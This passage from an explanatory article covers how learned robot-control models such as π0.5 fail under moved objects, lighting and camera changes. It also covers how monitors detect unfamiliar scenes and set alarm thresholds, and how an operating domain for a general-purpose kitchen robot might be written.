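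Many outcomes can also change even when the net loss is small. *RoboCasa-Shift* (2026) pairs each altered household run with a matching unaltered one. Under the mildest lighting change, 7 of 80 pairs went from success to failure and 6 from failure to success. This net loss of one run is no evidence of harm. When the robot's base was shifted furthest, 24 pairs went from success to failure and only 3 from failure to success.

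### Tests on physical arms

*LIBERO-VPro* (2026) reports 200 runs on a physical arm, with π0.5 and LaWAM, a model that also predicts how the scene will develop. Each number in the table is successes out of ten:

| Change | π0.5, pick and place | π0.5, move an object | LaWAM, pick and place | LaWAM, move an object | Ordinary for a user? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | 8 | 8 | – |
| Target moved nearby, another object in its usual place | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
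| Target hidden from the scene camera but visible to the wrist camera | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Scene camera black | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | No, a hardware fault |
| Scene camera slightly delayed | 2 | 10 | 3 | 4 | Perhaps, on a slow connection |

Ten runs give only rough percentages, but a fall from ten successes to one or none is too large to be chance. The case with the object in the wrong place is the most worrying, because people often rearrange their worktops. In the matching simulation, π0.5 succeeded in 93% of runs when a distractor of the target's colour was elsewhere in the scene, but in only 22% when the distractor was at the target's usual position.

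The effects were milder in a second physical test of the same model. In *Ego Guidance* (2026), π0.5 transferred a cucumber in nine of ten runs, but in seven with a different background and four with a carrot beside the cucumber. It handed over a flower in nine runs, but in two with a different background and three with more flowers nearby. In the lighting test, it succeeded seven times with the cucumber and five with the flower. That test used a coloured light that cycled 1.5 times per second, so its results are weak evidence of how the model would perform in ordinary kitchens.

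Clutter is a problem for other controllers as well as learned ones. *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026) found that the success rate for picking up a partly hidden object fell by more than half when five or more other objects were nearby. A planner built from separate modules did nearly twice as well as the best general-purpose model, but it also did worse in clutter.

### Detecting an unfamiliar scene

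A robot that can detect when it has left its training distribution could stop before it does harm. The usual design computes a score and triggers a fallback action when the score crosses a threshold.

One kind of score uses the model's features, the lists of numbers that a neural network computes from an image before it produces its output. The developer stores the features of the training images, and the robot measures how far a new image's features are from the stored ones. For the summer-trained delivery robot, the first snowy pavement should give a large distance, but only if the features respond to snow.

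Another kind of score measures disagreement. A developer can train five controllers on the same data from different random starting values. On a familiar pavement they might all steer within 2° of each other, while in snow one might turn left and another right. Running five models takes a lot of computation, so *FailureSpot* (2026) describes a version that needs only one. The model plans several steps ahead, then plans again before completing them, and the score measures how much the two plans differ on the steps they share.

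These scores can miss a model that is consistently wrong. An arm that reaches smoothly for the wrong object may produce plans that agree perfectly with one another. Sentinel, a monitor in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), therefore also uses a vision-language model to check from video whether the robot is making progress on the task.

Speed also matters. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) evaluated failure detectors on six tasks with physical robots, but the three existing methods it compared were too slow to keep up with the robot, so it had to run them on recordings.

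#### Choosing the threshold

Developers often set the threshold from successful runs, with a method called conformal prediction. Suppose the delivery company records the highest score on each of 99 successful trips and uses the 95th lowest as its threshold. If the next successful trip takes place under the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in a ranking of all 100 trips. It exceeds the threshold in 5 of those places, so the false alarm rate is 5%.

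The company has to use whole trips for this. If it allowed false alarms in 0.1% of individual checks and the robot made 600 independent checks per trip, about 45% of successful trips (1 − 0.999⁶⁰⁰) would include at least one alarm.

The 5% applies only to successful trips like the recorded ones, and it does not limit how many failures the monitor misses. To see the trade-off, suppose that out of 1,000 trips 900 would succeed and 100 would fail without a monitor, with these hypothetical results:

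| Threshold | False alarms in 900 good trips | Missed failures in 100 bad trips |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180 (20%) | 5 |
| 3 | 45 (5%) | 30 |
| 4 | 9 (1%) | 60 |

Lowering the threshold from 4 to 3 adds 36 needless stops and catches 30 more failures, or 1.2 stops per failure caught. Lowering it from 3 to 2 adds 135 needless stops and catches 25 more failures, or 5.4 stops per failure. This second step is a bad choice if the typical failure is a late parcel, but a very good one if it is a collision. The alarm also has to come early enough, so *Progress Probes P²* (2026) defines a good monitor as one that combines few false alarms with early detection. If the alarm comes two seconds late, a delivery robot moving at 1.5 metres per second travels three metres in that time.

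After an alarm, the robot in *SAFE* (2025) abandons the task or a person takes control. The 2023 driving paper mentioned at the start also suggests switching to a backup that uses different training data or sensors. Stopping is usually a sensible fallback for a robot on a pavement, but a robot arm holding a pan of hot oil needs somewhere to put it down.

The monitor must also work in conditions where the controller does not. *Tailored Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Learning Systems* (2022) therefore argues that an uncertainty estimator needs a wider operating domain than the model it monitors. Testers should try a delivery robot's monitor in snow even if the company never intends to deliver in snow.

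### Does a fall under a small change break the specification?

Suppose a model puts a can of soup in the basket in 97% of benchmark runs, but fails when the can starts 20 cm further to the left. One view is that this is a conformity failure, because the instruction is the same and people move cans in ordinary use. The other view is that the benchmark's conditions are the only specification, so the drop in success rate measures robustness.

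The second view is partly right, because researchers who train a model on LIBERO have not promised that it will work in kitchens. A tester who decides after the run that a change was "ordinary" can also count any failure as a broken promise. Some of the changes, such as a 75° camera shift, are far from ordinary.

But treating LIBERO as the specification makes the training distribution the boundary in practice, because the test tasks barely differ from the training tasks. A model could conform fully even if it tries to grasp a bottle that isn't there. The boundary would also move whenever somebody retrained the model. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 runs with altered scenes, and its success rate under camera changes rose from 55.6% to 92.8%. If the training data defined the boundary, this retraining would have turned the same camera tests from robustness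 tests into conformity tests, although nothing had changed for a user.

The benchmark view is therefore reasonable for a research model, as long as its developers claim no more than a LIBERO score. Once a company offers a robot for use in homes, the first view is more convincing for changes that the customer would not think worth mentioning. Tests with everyday hardware drift, or with a moved or swapped object, would then be conformity tests. On the evidence from 2026, the models nearly pass the drift tests, but many fail when an object is moved or swapped. A test with a camera mounted 25° off would still be a robustness test.

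### A written domain for a general-purpose robot

The delivery robot has one job, so its requirement S is fixed. A general-purpose robot receives a new requirement with every instruction, so each element of its domain has to be a pair of surroundings and an instruction. *Humanoid Factors* (2026) makes a related contrast between earlier robots, built for a narrow operating context, and humanoids meant for many tasks in everyday places.

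For a kitchen robot, such a document might contain:

| Part of the domain | Possible limits |
|---|---|
| Robot's set-up | Cameras within 2° of their original direction, gripper pads at most 5% worn |
| Objects | Up to 1 kg, anywhere within reach, with up to ten others nearby, including similar ones |
| State of the scene | Drawers and containers open or closed |
| Light and appearance | Daylight or room lights, any tablecloth |
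| Instructions | Everyday English in any wording; the robot asks if the object is missing |
| Exclusions | Cleaning chemicals, open flames, unattended cooking |

Developers can take many of these entries from existing tests. *RoboSnap* (2026) describes six physical changes that would suit the list, including a 10 cm shift of the object, a tablecloth, extra fruit on the table and switching off the room light. Cui and colleagues report which hardware changes each model tolerates. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a railway application in which experts set acceptable limits for image brightness, rotation (30° either way) and the position of the part in the image (5 mm).

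The exclusions are the hardest part to write. Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* that safety also depends on context, on what the user means and on physical consequences that are hard to model. Someone who asks a robot to clean the kitchen expects it not to mix bleach with ammonia, even without saying so. Switching off a building's electricity is safe during scheduled maintenance but dangerous at other times. Limits on conditions such as light and object weight do not capture either case, so the document would also need rules about consequences.

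The benchmarks measure models against LIBERO's tasks or against changes that researchers chose, not against a domain that the models' developers wrote. They therefore don't show whether any developer of a general-purpose robot has published such a domain.
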